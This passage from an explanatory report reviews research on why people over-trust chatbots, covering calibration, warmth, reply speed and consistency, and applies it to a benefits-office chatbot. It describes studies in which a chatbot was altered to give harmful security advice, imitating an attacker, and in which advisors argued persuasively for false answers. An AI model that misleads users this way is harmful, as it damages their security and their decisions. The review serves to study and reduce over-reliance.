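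Participants seemed to favour the model more because of what it wrote than because of their beliefs about machines in general. Nobody told them whether their advisor was a person or an AI. About half of those talking to a person thought it was an AI, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than the rest.

### Does trust start high and only fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. GPT-5 won over 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, though the researchers had expected people to be cautious at first and to defer only once the advisor had proved itself. When the advisor had a perfect record, that share rose to 90% by the end, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In Experiment 1, the share won over by an advisor that was right half the time fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations.

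The claim that trust "starts high" is well supported for people who are unsure of their answer. The claim that it is "lost rather than gained" is weaker, and Experiment 3 is the best reason to doubt it. Among people who were sure of their answer, feedback raised reliance on the always-right advisor by 29 points, from 38% to 67%, and lowered reliance on the always-wrong one by 27 points, from 48% to 21%. With about 50 people in each group, the gain is around three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Among unsure participants, 90% already followed the advisor without feedback, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this high starting point left little room for trust to rise.

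The comparison in Experiment 4 has a further problem, because the advisor with a perfect record always argued for the truth in the first conversation but was wrong half the time in the last. A fairer starting point is the first conversation with the mixed advisor, which was also right about half the time. Measured from there, a perfect record raised persuasion from 74% to 90%, although the increase was less certain with a different baseline. A better summary would be that unsure people start out relying on an advisor almost fully, and can come to rely on it more or less if they find out the answers.

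Not all of this reliance is trust, either. Participants heard an argument before they changed their minds, and some may have found it convincing regardless of who made it. The much lower figures for bare hints suggest that the argument itself accounted for much of the reliance.

How far this applies to the benefits chatbot depends on several features of the experiments:

- All the participants in Experiments 1 to 3 were psychology students at one American university. The adults in Experiment 4 also relied heavily on the model from the start, but all of them got feedback. The finding that people can't learn without it therefore rests entirely on students.
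- The advisor was trying to win. An ordinary chatbot may say that it is unsure or back down when challenged, which would reduce over-reliance. GPT-4.5 itself sometimes gave up on a false answer. GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then removed the questions most likely to make a model give in.
- Nobody earned more for getting the answers right. A claimant may check more carefully, but she may also be more anxious to hear a "yes".
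- Nobody asked participants for anything private. The results bear on whether the claimant will believe the eligibility answer, and they say almost nothing about whether she will upload her payslips.

These reasons for caution cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. An office that designs its chatbot to overcome claimants' distrust has probably misjudged how much they trust it to begin with.

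### What users can tell from the answer itself

Without feedback, users judge a chatbot's answer mostly from the reply itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. As a language model produces an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. These probabilities indicate fairly well how likely the answer is to be right, but chatbots don't usually display them. The researchers compared the model's confidence, as measured by these probabilities, with the judgments of 301 people in the United States, who read the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

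One of their measures is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap in each band between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in a band and N is the total number of answers. If people are 90% sure of the answers in a band and only 60% of those answers are right, the band has a gap of 30 points. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's average gap was about 29 points, mostly because they overestimated the model's accuracy.

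This is partly because the researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which made the questions harder than usual. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so someone who reasonably assumed that a chatbot gets most questions right would look overconfident in this test.

The other measure, which is harder to dismiss, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The models' hidden confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people scored about 0.59 or 0.60. In a statement released by UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls the difference a "discrimination gap". Very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached the reader.

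One reason may be how the explanations were produced. The model chose an answer first and then explained it, so its explanations were as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in ordinary use, because a model goes on to produce text that fits the answer it has already chosen.

The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about 9 words. People were more confident in the short explanations than in the bare replies, and more confident still in the long ones. But the longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong (0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare replies). An office that lengthens its chatbot's replies to be thorough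 may therefore unintentionally increase over-reliance.

In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they agreed with it. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers. Jones and colleagues found that self-rated expertise did not help people resist a persuasive advisor, but enjoying effortful thinking helped slightly.

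Steyvers and his team tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini, all far behind current models. A newer model would answer more of the questions correctly, which would shrink users' overestimate of its accuracy, but its remaining errors might not be easier to spot.

### Confident wording in several languages

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were less confident in a chatbot's answer when it began with "I am not sure", and this was true for every model. Matching such phrases to the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The benefit depends on the model sounding sure only when its answer is likely to be right.

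In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and had them include a phrase showing how certain they were. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of the English answers it worded as certain, and in 15% to 18% of those in the other languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model from Meta, the figure was 36% in English and 66% in German.

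When GPT-4o worded an answer confidently in English, that was some indication the answer was right, since its error rate on confident answers was below its overall English rate of about 19%. Llama's confident wording was almost no indication, because about a third of its English answers were wrong, both overall and among the confident ones.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw difficult geography questions, half in English and half in the other language, with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers left Mandarin out of this part because the models produced too few phrases expressing doubt in it.

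People relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Bilingual people also relied on doubtful phrases more often when reading Japanese than when reading English. Such phrases are common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness rather than as a warning. GPT-4o used doubtful phrases much more in Japanese, but this may not have made its users more cautious.

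Rathi and colleagues calculate "overreliance risk" by multiplying the share of confident answers that are wrong by the rate at which people rely on confident wording. They estimate that about 7% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers in English and 12% in Japanese would be both wrong and relied on. These are shares of all confidently worded answers, whereas a rate of over-reliance counts only wrong answers. The two rates they multiply come from different sets of questions, and nobody in the study saw a complete answer.

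Still, the language comparison is useful to an office whose claimants speak several languages. A warning can lose its effect in translation even if its literal meaning is preserved, so the office should measure over-reliance separately in each language it offers.

### Advice that people doubted and followed

In these studies people could accept an answer without acting on it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) watched 15 people, none of them security professionals, set up a simulated work laptop with a chatbot's help. The five tasks covered passwords, a firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the automatic screen lock. The chatbot's advice was generally sound for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers switched to a version trained to give harmful advice, such as disabling the screen lock, to imitate what an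 attacker might do to a company's chatbot. Participants believed they were testing how useful the chatbot was.

Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. That makes 20 tasks out of 30, but elsewhere the paper reports 16, so it is safest to say that people followed bad advice in somewhat more than half of the tasks.

Their ratings were more discerning. The researchers classed participants as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 tasks when its advice was good and in only 11 of 28 when it was bad. Some people doubted the advice but followed it anyway. One participant, who had never configured a firewall, had little confidence in the chatbot's firewall instructions but did as it said. Similarly, the students in Experiment 1 gave the always-wrong advisor an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its final answer.

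Familiarity with the subject helped people recognize bad advice. When the bad advice concerned encryption or the screen lock, 9 of the 11 ratings showed distrust. People could see why leaving a computer unlocked is risky. The bad antivirus advice was to run several programs at once. This is a mistake but sounds like extra protection, and only 2 of 6 participants distrusted it. A wrong eligibility rule that sounds fair may be just as hard for a claimant to catch.

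Participants also judged the advice by the accuracy of the directions that came with it. One person rejected the suggestion to disable the screen lock but still rated the chatbot higher than before, apparently because it had correctly described where to find the setting. Another lost all trust in it after looking for a firewall setting in the wrong program. Similarly, a benefits chatbot that guides people smoothly to the upload button could lead them to trust its eligibility answers without good reason.

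With 15 participants, these counts are imprecise. The bad advice always came last, so the study can't separate its effect from that of a good start. Participants had no internet access, and the task instructions told them to act on the chatbot's advice, which probably increased compliance. But Lit and colleagues argue that an employee told to use a company chatbot is in much the same position, and a claimant whose office has closed its telephone line is partly in that position too.

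Both studies suggest that users are unlikely to work out why a chatbot is wrong. None of the 15 people reported suspecting the deception. In Experiment 1, students who had learned that their advisor was always wrong thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

### When users find out the answer

If people need feedback to judge a chatbot, how well they judge it depends heavily on whether the task provides any. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life may come late, have several possible causes, or never come. The table shows how this applies to some common tasks and to the benefits example.

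| Task | What the user finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a setting on a computer | Whether the setting is where the chatbot said | Within seconds |
| Writing a short program | Whether it runs, but not whether it is right in every case | Within minutes |
| Improving a job application | Whether they got the job, which also depends on the other applicants | After weeks |
| Choosing a pension or a diet | How things turned out, with many other causes involved | After years |
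| Settling a family quarrel or a political question | Often nothing conclusive | Perhaps never |
| Asking about rent support and hearing "yes" | The office's decision on the claim | After weeks |
| Asking about rent support and hearing "no" | Usually nothing, unless they apply anyway | Perhaps never |

The benefits chatbot gives users selective feedback, which can be worse than too little feedback. Suppose it tells 100 people "yes, you qualify" and another 100 "no", and that 10 of the "yes" answers and 30 of the "no" answers are wrong. It is right 80% of the time. But if everyone told "yes" applies and learns the result, and nobody told "no" applies, the chatbot will appear to claimants to be right 90% of the time. The 30 people wrongly told "no" will miss out on money they were due and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

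Even if users learned whether each answer was right, they would need time to judge a chatbot's reliability. Users would quickly spot an advisor that was wrong four times in a row. But a claimant who checked four answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of finding no mistakes, and most claimants will ask fewer than four questions.

The payslip request offers still less to learn from, because the website will confirm only that the file has arrived.

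## Warmth, small talk and reply timing

A claimant who can't check an answer about her eligibility can still notice whether the chatbot is friendly, whether it remembers what she said and how quickly it replies. These humanlike cues, or features that make a chatbot seem like a person, could each affect her trust differently.

### What each cue could change

| Cue | What a claimant may take it to mean | What it depends on |
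|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | The chatbot, or the office behind it, wishes her well | Training and the system prompt |
| Small talk | They have got to know each other a little | Whether the designer left room for chat |
| Memory of earlier remarks | It has understood her case | What the software stores and passes to the model |
| Matching her style | It is like her | How well the model imitates text |
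| Gradual typing | Someone is composing a reply for her | How the model produces text, or an animation |
| A fast reply | It is sure of the answer | Hardware, how busy the service is, and how long the model works before replying |

Warmth is language that leads people to infer good intentions, friendliness or care. Warmth and small talk mainly affect people's judgments of a chatbot's benevolence rather than its ability. But people who like an adviser may also come to think it more able, as they did with the joking computers in the early experiments.

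Memory can make a chatbot's answers more accurate. If the claimant mentions early on that her adult son has moved out, the chatbot can take this into account in later answers. A remark hoping that her son is settling in well uses the same memory but gives her no information about the calculation. It may even put her off uploading her payslips, because it reminds her that the system keeps what she types.

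Copying a user's vocabulary and sentence length can make a reply easier for her to follow, and may also make the chatbot seem similar to her. But the chatbot risks matching her opinion too. If a claimant writes as if she surely doesn't qualify, it could give her a pessimistic answer just because she sounded pessimistic.

Some chatbots display a reply as the model produces it, so the reader can start reading sooner. Others show a typing animation before displaying a reply that is already finished. Both may give the impression of a person typing, but the animation has no other purpose.

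Builders have arguments like these about memory, style matching and gradual typing, but little direct evidence of how these features affect trust. Researchers have done more to test tone and reply speed.

### A chatty health assistant that was always wrong

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was highly conversational with some participants and much less so with others, and participants then rated its credibility.

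People found the false information more credible when it came from the highly conversational version. Liao and Sundar explain this through the machine heuristic, arguing that conversation weakened people's belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that a chatbot's reply is so specific to the user's question that it "seems very tailored". A reply that repeats a claimant's circumstances could give her the same impression, even if it then recites a general rule that doesn't apply to her.

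The experiment also varied what participants could do about their doubts:

- Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect.
- Some had to click a button that checked the information before they could go on.
- Some could click such a button if they wished.
- The rest had no way to verify anything.

Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, not among those who merely saw the warning icon. Nearly half of the participants clicked when they had the choice. McVerry's article gives no effect sizes, so a builder can't tell from it how much the conversational style changed credibility, or whether checking fully reversed that effect.

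The result for people who clicked also needs care, because those who choose to check an answer are probably the ones who already doubt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average credibility is 5.0 out of 7 when nobody has a button. When everyone has an optional one, half of them click it and rate the assistant 3.5, while the other half don't click and rate it 5.5. Comparing the two halves suggests that checking lowers credibility by 2 points. But the average across everyone who had the button is 4.5, only half a point below the group without one. If the button affects only the people who click it, its effect on them is

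effect of checking = (average without button − average with button) / share who click

which is 0.5 / 0.5, or 1 point. The other point of the gap was there before anybody clicked.

A required check avoids the problem because everyone in that group has to click, whatever they think of the assistant. Comparing that group with the people who had no way to verify would show the effect of checking fairly clearly. McVerry reports that people who could verify were more sceptical overall, which is encouraging, but does not give separate results for the required and optional checks.

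A more important limit for design is that every answer was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. In this experiment, a button that made people suspicious of everything would have done as well as one that helped them recognise errors. For the same reason, the study can't show whether a conversational style also makes people more willing to accept true answers.

### Warmth when half the answers are right

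In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, three right and three wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, search the web or use any other tool. They earned £0.10 for each question, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

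About half the participants used a neutral chatbot and the rest used a warm one. The warm chatbot's opening answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. Each began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic together. Rewriting finished answers avoids the loss of accuracy that researchers have found when they train models to be warm. The neutral chatbot scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one scored 5.7, so the study compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

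When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with it (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = .030). That would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. When the chatbot was right, warmth raised the odds by nearly as much (0.66, p = .057).

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases agreement specifically with wrong answers, because only that result was statistically significant. But the estimates for wrong and correct answers differ by only 0.06, and each has a standard error of about 0.34, so the results don't show that the effects differ. A more natural reading is that warmth made people somewhat more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot told them.

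That would still make matters worse for a service that is usually right. In the invented benefits example, claimants accepted 80% of the plain version's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Applying the two increases in odds to those rates gives about 89% and 58%. Discrimination, the gap between them, would fall from 40 points to about 31, because acceptance of right answers was already high and had less room to rise.

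The evidence for any effect is moderate. For wrong answers, the plausible range runs from almost no change to nearly four times the odds. When Yazan and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers together, which doubles the data, the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant (0.47, p = .077). Their analysis also adjusted for how much participants trusted chatbots in general, measured after the task. If talking to a warm chatbot raised that trust, the adjustment removed part of the effect they were looking for.

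Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people chose the correct option. This is compatible with the higher agreement because the questions had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one. Warmth didn't change how often people checked, either. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

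These habits bear directly on the problem with Liao and Sundar's optional button. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at other websites, so those who check and those who don't were probably different to begin with. The same thing appears in the results for accuracy. People who made more use of other AI tools got more questions right, but they did no better on the particular questions where they used such tools more than they usually did. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking one AI tool against another as a strategy, but careful people may simply do more checking and also answer better. (People may also check most on the questions they find hardest, which would hide a real benefit.)

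### Friendliness against competence

Suppose the benefits office has money to make its chatbot either friendlier or more capable. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two. Its 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. They discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationship advice.

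For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and, separately, of competence. For the other 57, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants experienced every combination and rated the chatbot after each pair of exchanges.

| Change in the chatbot | Effect on trust (seven-point scale) |
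|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | +1.97 |
| Competence, medium to maximal | +0.34 |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +0.54 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | no detectable change |
| Cognitive empathy, minimal to medium | +0.53 |
| Cognitive empathy, medium to maximal | no detectable change |
| Affective empathy, at any level | no detectable change |

Competence clearly mattered most, but much of its lead comes from how bad the minimal version was. That version was told to be barely competent, and nobody plans to release a chatbot like that. Going from medium to maximal competence added 0.34 points, less than the half-point added by the first step up in warmth. If a chatbot is already fairly good, a little friendliness may raise trust as much as a real improvement in competence, and will cost far less. An office that pursues trust ratings therefore has an incentive to spend money on friendliness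 when it should be improving competence.

Warmth also made the chatbot seem about 0.4 points more competent, although the researchers varied competence separately. So people's tendency to see those they like as more able seems to extend to language models. Cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by 0.7 to 0.8 points. This effect is more justified, because noticing that a claimant has misunderstood a question, or is really asking about a deadline, is part of doing the job well.

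All the outcomes were ratings, and the study doesn't compare trust with the accuracy of what the chatbot said. A chatbot instructed to seem competent may have gained trust by sounding more assured. Participants also saw nine versions one after another, while a claimant sees only one, and seeing them in sequence makes differences easy to notice and perhaps to exaggerate.

The topic made no difference to trust. But when people discussed relationships or healthy living, they found the chatbot more humanlike than when they discussed biology or history, and some of them felt closer to it. Asking for help with the rent is more like the personal topics, so a claimant might form more of a bond with the benefits chatbot than we would expect from such a dry subject.

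### Fast replies and slow ones

People who answer quickly are often sure of themselves, and observers know this. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested whether observers also infer a machine's confidence from its speed. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched an agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident it was from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly another participant in some rounds and a robot in others, but the same procedure generated both agents' choices and response times.

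Observers thought faster choices were more confident, and this effect was about a quarter stronger for the robot than for the person. They also rated the robot as more confident overall (54 against 46) and more trustworthy, though it performed identically to the person. In two later experiments that varied speed, faster choices again seemed more confident. In one, the agent had to pick the country with the larger or smaller population, and whether it picked correctly made no significant difference to how confident it seemed.

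Expectations explain part of the robot's advantage. In the final experiment, observers first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, and observers still judged the one that had been more accurate to be more confident.

A language model's reply speed is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Speed depends on the hardware and the number of other users, and many current models can work through a problem at length before replying, which makes them slower and often more accurate. A claimant who reads speed as confidence could favour the hastier answer.

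*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a GPT-4o chatbot for three writing or advice tasks. Each person was assigned a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first words of every reply appeared, and the rest followed at the same pace for everyone. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though the longer waits sometimes led to frustration or doubts about reliability.

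Both results can be true. A quick reply may come across as both confident and a little careless, and which impression matters probably depends on the task. Colombatto and Fleming's agents usually chose between two options within a few seconds. The participants in Tan's study wanted slogans, or advice for a friend thinking of changing career, which are requests a person would be expected to stop and think about. An eligibility question resembles both, because it has a yes-or-no answer that a careful adviser would take time to work out.

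Neither study links reply speed to whether people accept right or wrong advice. Colombatto and Fleming ran an experiment in which people followed advice more readily from an algorithm than from another person, but the experiment didn't vary how fast the advice came. Tan and colleagues logged what people did with the chatbot, including how often they wrote new prompts and copied its text, and found that the delay didn't affect any of this behavior.

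Tan and colleagues call delay a design variable with ethical implications. A developer might be tempted to make an unchanged chatbot seem more thoughtful by delaying each reply by seven seconds. That would mislead claimants about how the answer was produced and make them wait longer for it.

### Where humanlike design made no difference

Before language models became common, most customer service chatbots guessed which request on a fixed list a message matched and sent a prepared reply. Law, Følstad and van As (2022), in *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, built one for an imaginary bank and had 251 people use it. Some got a version with a human name, a human face and informal pleasantries, while others got a plainer one. Everyone asked about loan interest, then about how to apply for a loan, then about an appointment with an adviser.

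In some versions the chatbot failed to understand the loan application question and asked the person to rephrase it. It then either recovered or kept failing. Trust in the second task was lowest among people whose chatbot kept failing. Law and colleagues found that a humanlike manner made no difference to how much trust changed, although earlier research on robots had suggested it would limit the loss of trust. That loss didn't carry over to the third task, where the chatbot worked again.

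This is good evidence that a name and a face won't make up for a chatbot's visible failures. It is weaker evidence about a modern chatbot whose failures are hard to see. The bank's customers could tell that something had gone wrong because the chatbot told them it hadn't understood. A claimant who gets a fluent, friendly but wrong answer has no such warning, so this is when the chatbot's manner can influence her most.

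A survey seems to support the same conclusion. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 University of Edinburgh students how much they trusted ChatGPT overall and how they rated it on seven qualities. Perceived expertise and ethical risk predicted overall trust best. How humanlike the students found ChatGPT did not significantly predict it.

This finding shows which ratings went together, not that users ranked human-likeness among the things that matter least to them. It also has two weaknesses as evidence about design. All the students were rating the same product, so the survey can't show what would happen if its developers made ChatGPT colder or chattier. And if a friendly manner raises trust by making a chatbot seem more expert, as the ratings in the Los Angeles study suggest it might, an analysis that includes perceived expertise will attribute that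 effect to expertise instead of friendliness.

In the survey, overall trust correlated most strongly with confidence in ChatGPT's ability to cite sources, a task at which it was known to be unreliable. This is a reason to doubt that perceived expertise is a sound basis for trust.

### How a cue can work on people who dismiss it

After the quiz, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. Only 7 of the 199 mentioned its warmth, and 4 of them counted it against the chatbot. One said the chatbot had often been wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers infer that warmth influenced participants subconsciously, which may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations.

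Most people may really have been unaffected by the tone. Agreement can rise from 50% to 67% if only 17 people in every 100 change their answer, and the other 83 would be right to say that the tone made no difference to them. The average effect can still matter to a service with thousands of users.

Participants also can't observe what they would have done with the other version. A participant who agreed with the warm chatbot can report that it was friendly and that she agreed with it, but she can't observe whether the friendliness changed her answer, because she never saw the neutral one answer the same question. Researchers can estimate the effect of tone on a group by randomly assigning people to versions, but they can't tell which individuals it affected.

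A cue can also affect trust through something else that people do notice. If warmth makes a chatbot seem more competent, someone can honestly say she trusted it because it seemed to know its subject, even though its warmth was part of the cause. Participants in Yazan's study said they mostly looked for agreement between sources. The study's questions ensured that sources would often conflict, and in those cases a friendly tone could have swayed participants' decisions without anyone giving it as a reason.

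If the benefits office asks claimants whether the chatbot's friendliness affected them, it will learn something about their opinions but very little about the effect. Interviews are more useful for finding out whether the tone annoys people.

### Cues a designer has grounds to use

There is a reasonably good case for ordinary courtesy if its purpose is to make the service bearable to use. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, moving from minimal to medium warmth reduced frustration by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, and moving to maximal warmth reduced it hardly any further. A polite greeting and a kind sentence with bad news are probably enough. Emojis, praise for the question and claims to share the user's feelings have no comparable benefit to justify the risk of more agreement with wrong answers. It also seems sensible to word the eligibility verdict neutrally, because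 that is the part a claimant needs to assess.

Memory is worth having when the chatbot uses it openly. Before it gives a verdict, it can list the rent, earnings and household members it is relying on, so that the claimant can correct any mistakes. This may well also raise her trust. Matching her language and reading level is also justified, because she can't judge an answer she doesn't understand.

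Small talk is harder to defend. REA's small talk had no detectable effect on what people would pay, and a person worried about rent hasn't come to chat. If she starts chatting, the chatbot can answer pleasantly. But a designer who places small talk just before the payslip request is using it to get past her caution about who will see the file, without telling her who will see it.

Replies should arrive as soon as they are ready. If the model needs 20 seconds to check several rules, a truthful message about what it is doing lets her know that the service hasn't broken. The service can also show text as the model produces it, but simulated typing and artificial pauses meant to look like thought have no good use here. A deliberate pause before she acts on an answer could be legitimate if it is meant to make her think. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-designed delays helped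 people distinguish right advice from wrong, and an office that adds a delay should test whether it has that effect.

Even mild warmth raised trust ratings, so a courteous version should have to pass the release rule like any other. Changing one cue at a time matters, because the bank experiment tested the name, face and pleasantries together, and a positive result would not have shown which of them to keep.

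## Consistent answers and a stable identity

A courteous chatbot may still tell a claimant on Monday that she qualifies for rent support and on Tuesday, given the same facts, that she doesn't. At least one answer must be wrong, so she learns something about the chatbot's reliability even without knowing the correct decision. But few claimants ask twice, so the office has to check on their behalf for inconsistency, which can take several forms.

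| What should stay the same | How it might fail | Usual causes |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a repeated question | "Yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday | Random choice of words, or sensitivity to phrasing |
| Facts and conclusions within a conversation | The chatbot counts her son as living at home after she said he had left | Text missing from the context window, or giving way when she objects |
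| Character and memory over time | A plain, careful assistant turns chatty, or has no record of her case | Drift, missing records, or a new model |

A chatbot has a stable identity if it keeps the same name, character, values and memory within a conversation, between conversations and across updates. It can have a stable identity without giving correct answers, and vice versa.

### Asking the same question again

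When a language model writes a reply, the software usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the more likely words. Two replies to the same question can differ at an early word and reach opposite conclusions, because the probabilities of later words depend on the earlier ones.

Lowering the temperature makes the model give nearly the same reply to the same text every time, but it will repeat its most likely answer even when that answer is wrong. A low temperature also doesn't help much if the claimant writes "my boy's gone" instead of "my adult son has moved out", because the model then starts from different text.

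*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) includes ten answers that GPT-4 gave to a puzzle about three women. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is which woman has an older brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies name Keira first, so anyone who relied on the most common opening answer would have got the puzzle wrong. Some of these eight replies then contradict themselves by explaining that Keira's brother must be younger than she is.

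### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no eligibility questions correctly 70% of the time, and the office runs one question five times and gets the same verdict each time. If the errors are independent, each run has its own 70% chance of being right, whatever the other runs produced:

P(all five right) = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

P(all five wrong) = 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong verdict, so five wrong runs agree too. The chance that a unanimous verdict is right is therefore

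0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 98.6%

If the model instead gives every question a fixed answer, the last four runs add no information, and the chance is still 70%.

Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Let f be the share of questions on which the model always repeats itself, and suppose that 70% of those fixed answers are right. On the remaining questions, its errors are independent. Then

P(right | five agree) = [0.7f + 0.7⁵(1 − f)] / [f + (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵)(1 − f)]

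| Share of questions with a fixed answer | Questions on which all five runs agree | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 59% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

Even a few fixed answers are a serious problem because they always produce agreement. If 10% of questions have fixed answers, those questions account for about 40% of all unanimous verdicts.

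The office can use the middle column to check whether the chatbot's errors are independent. If they were, a chatbot that was 70% accurate would be unanimous on only about one question in six. If the office finds five runs agreeing on most questions, and the chatbot is wrong 30% of the time, its errors are not independent and the figure of 98.6% doesn't apply. The office can measure the true figure by running questions that caseworkers have already decided and counting how often unanimous verdicts are right.

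A chatbot can easily make the same error every time. If its system prompt contains last year's earnings limit, every run will apply that limit. Checking the answer with a second model may help, but two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistake.

Taking a majority vote among five runs has the same weakness. It would raise accuracy from 70% to about 84% if errors were independent, but not at all if the model gave the same answer on every run. It is more reliable to have the language model collect the facts and an ordinary program apply the eligibility rules. The same facts then always lead to the same verdict, and staff can correct a wrong rule in one place. The model can still record the facts incorrectly.

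Agreement on an amount is stronger evidence of a correct answer than agreement on a "yes", because independent mistakes would seldom produce the same figure. But five runs that all omit the same allowance would produce the same wrong figure.

The office should also check that answers change when they ought to. It can run one set of tests that rewords a case without altering the facts, where the verdict should stay the same. In a second set, it can make a small change that matters, such as raising the claimant's earnings past the limit, and check that the verdict changes.

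### What people make of ten answers

Swoopes and her co-authors wanted to know whether seeing a model's varying answers would make people trust it more appropriately. Each of their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, considered one question and saw, in varying order, a single answer, ten answers together, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted. The researchers found no significant effect on ratings of trust or human-likeness, but with only four or five people per question, they could easily have missed one.

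The interviews are more informative. Several people treated consistent answers as a sign of accuracy. One asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and, after always getting the same main answer, said "I wouldn't even check Google". Another thought the model must be drawing on a reliable source. The model was right about Jupiter, but a wrong answer repeated every time would have looked just as reassuring.

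Conflicting answers made some participants more careful. One participant given the puzzle said a single answer would have inclined them to trust the model, but the conflicting ones showed that it had no idea. Another thought varied answers showed wider knowledge, and others found them more humanlike, since a person asked ten times would vary too. Swoopes and colleagues warn against treating consistency as the only sign of accuracy, because the model may produce the wrong answer more often than the right one, as it did with their puzzle.

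Showing claimants disagreements between runs may help them catch mistakes, but a message such as "five checks agree" could stop them from checking at all. The office can instead use repeated runs internally and send a case to a caseworker whenever they conflict.

### Contradictions within a conversation

A chatbot can contradict itself because it no longer has the relevant text. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the software must drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which may leave out details the user mentioned, such as a son who moved away. Text that still fits can also lose influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies in which models followed instructions less faithfully, or reverted to their default behaviour, as conversations grew longer.

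For facts, a separate record is a better safeguard than a longer context window. The software can save each fact the claimant confirms and send the whole list to the model with every message.

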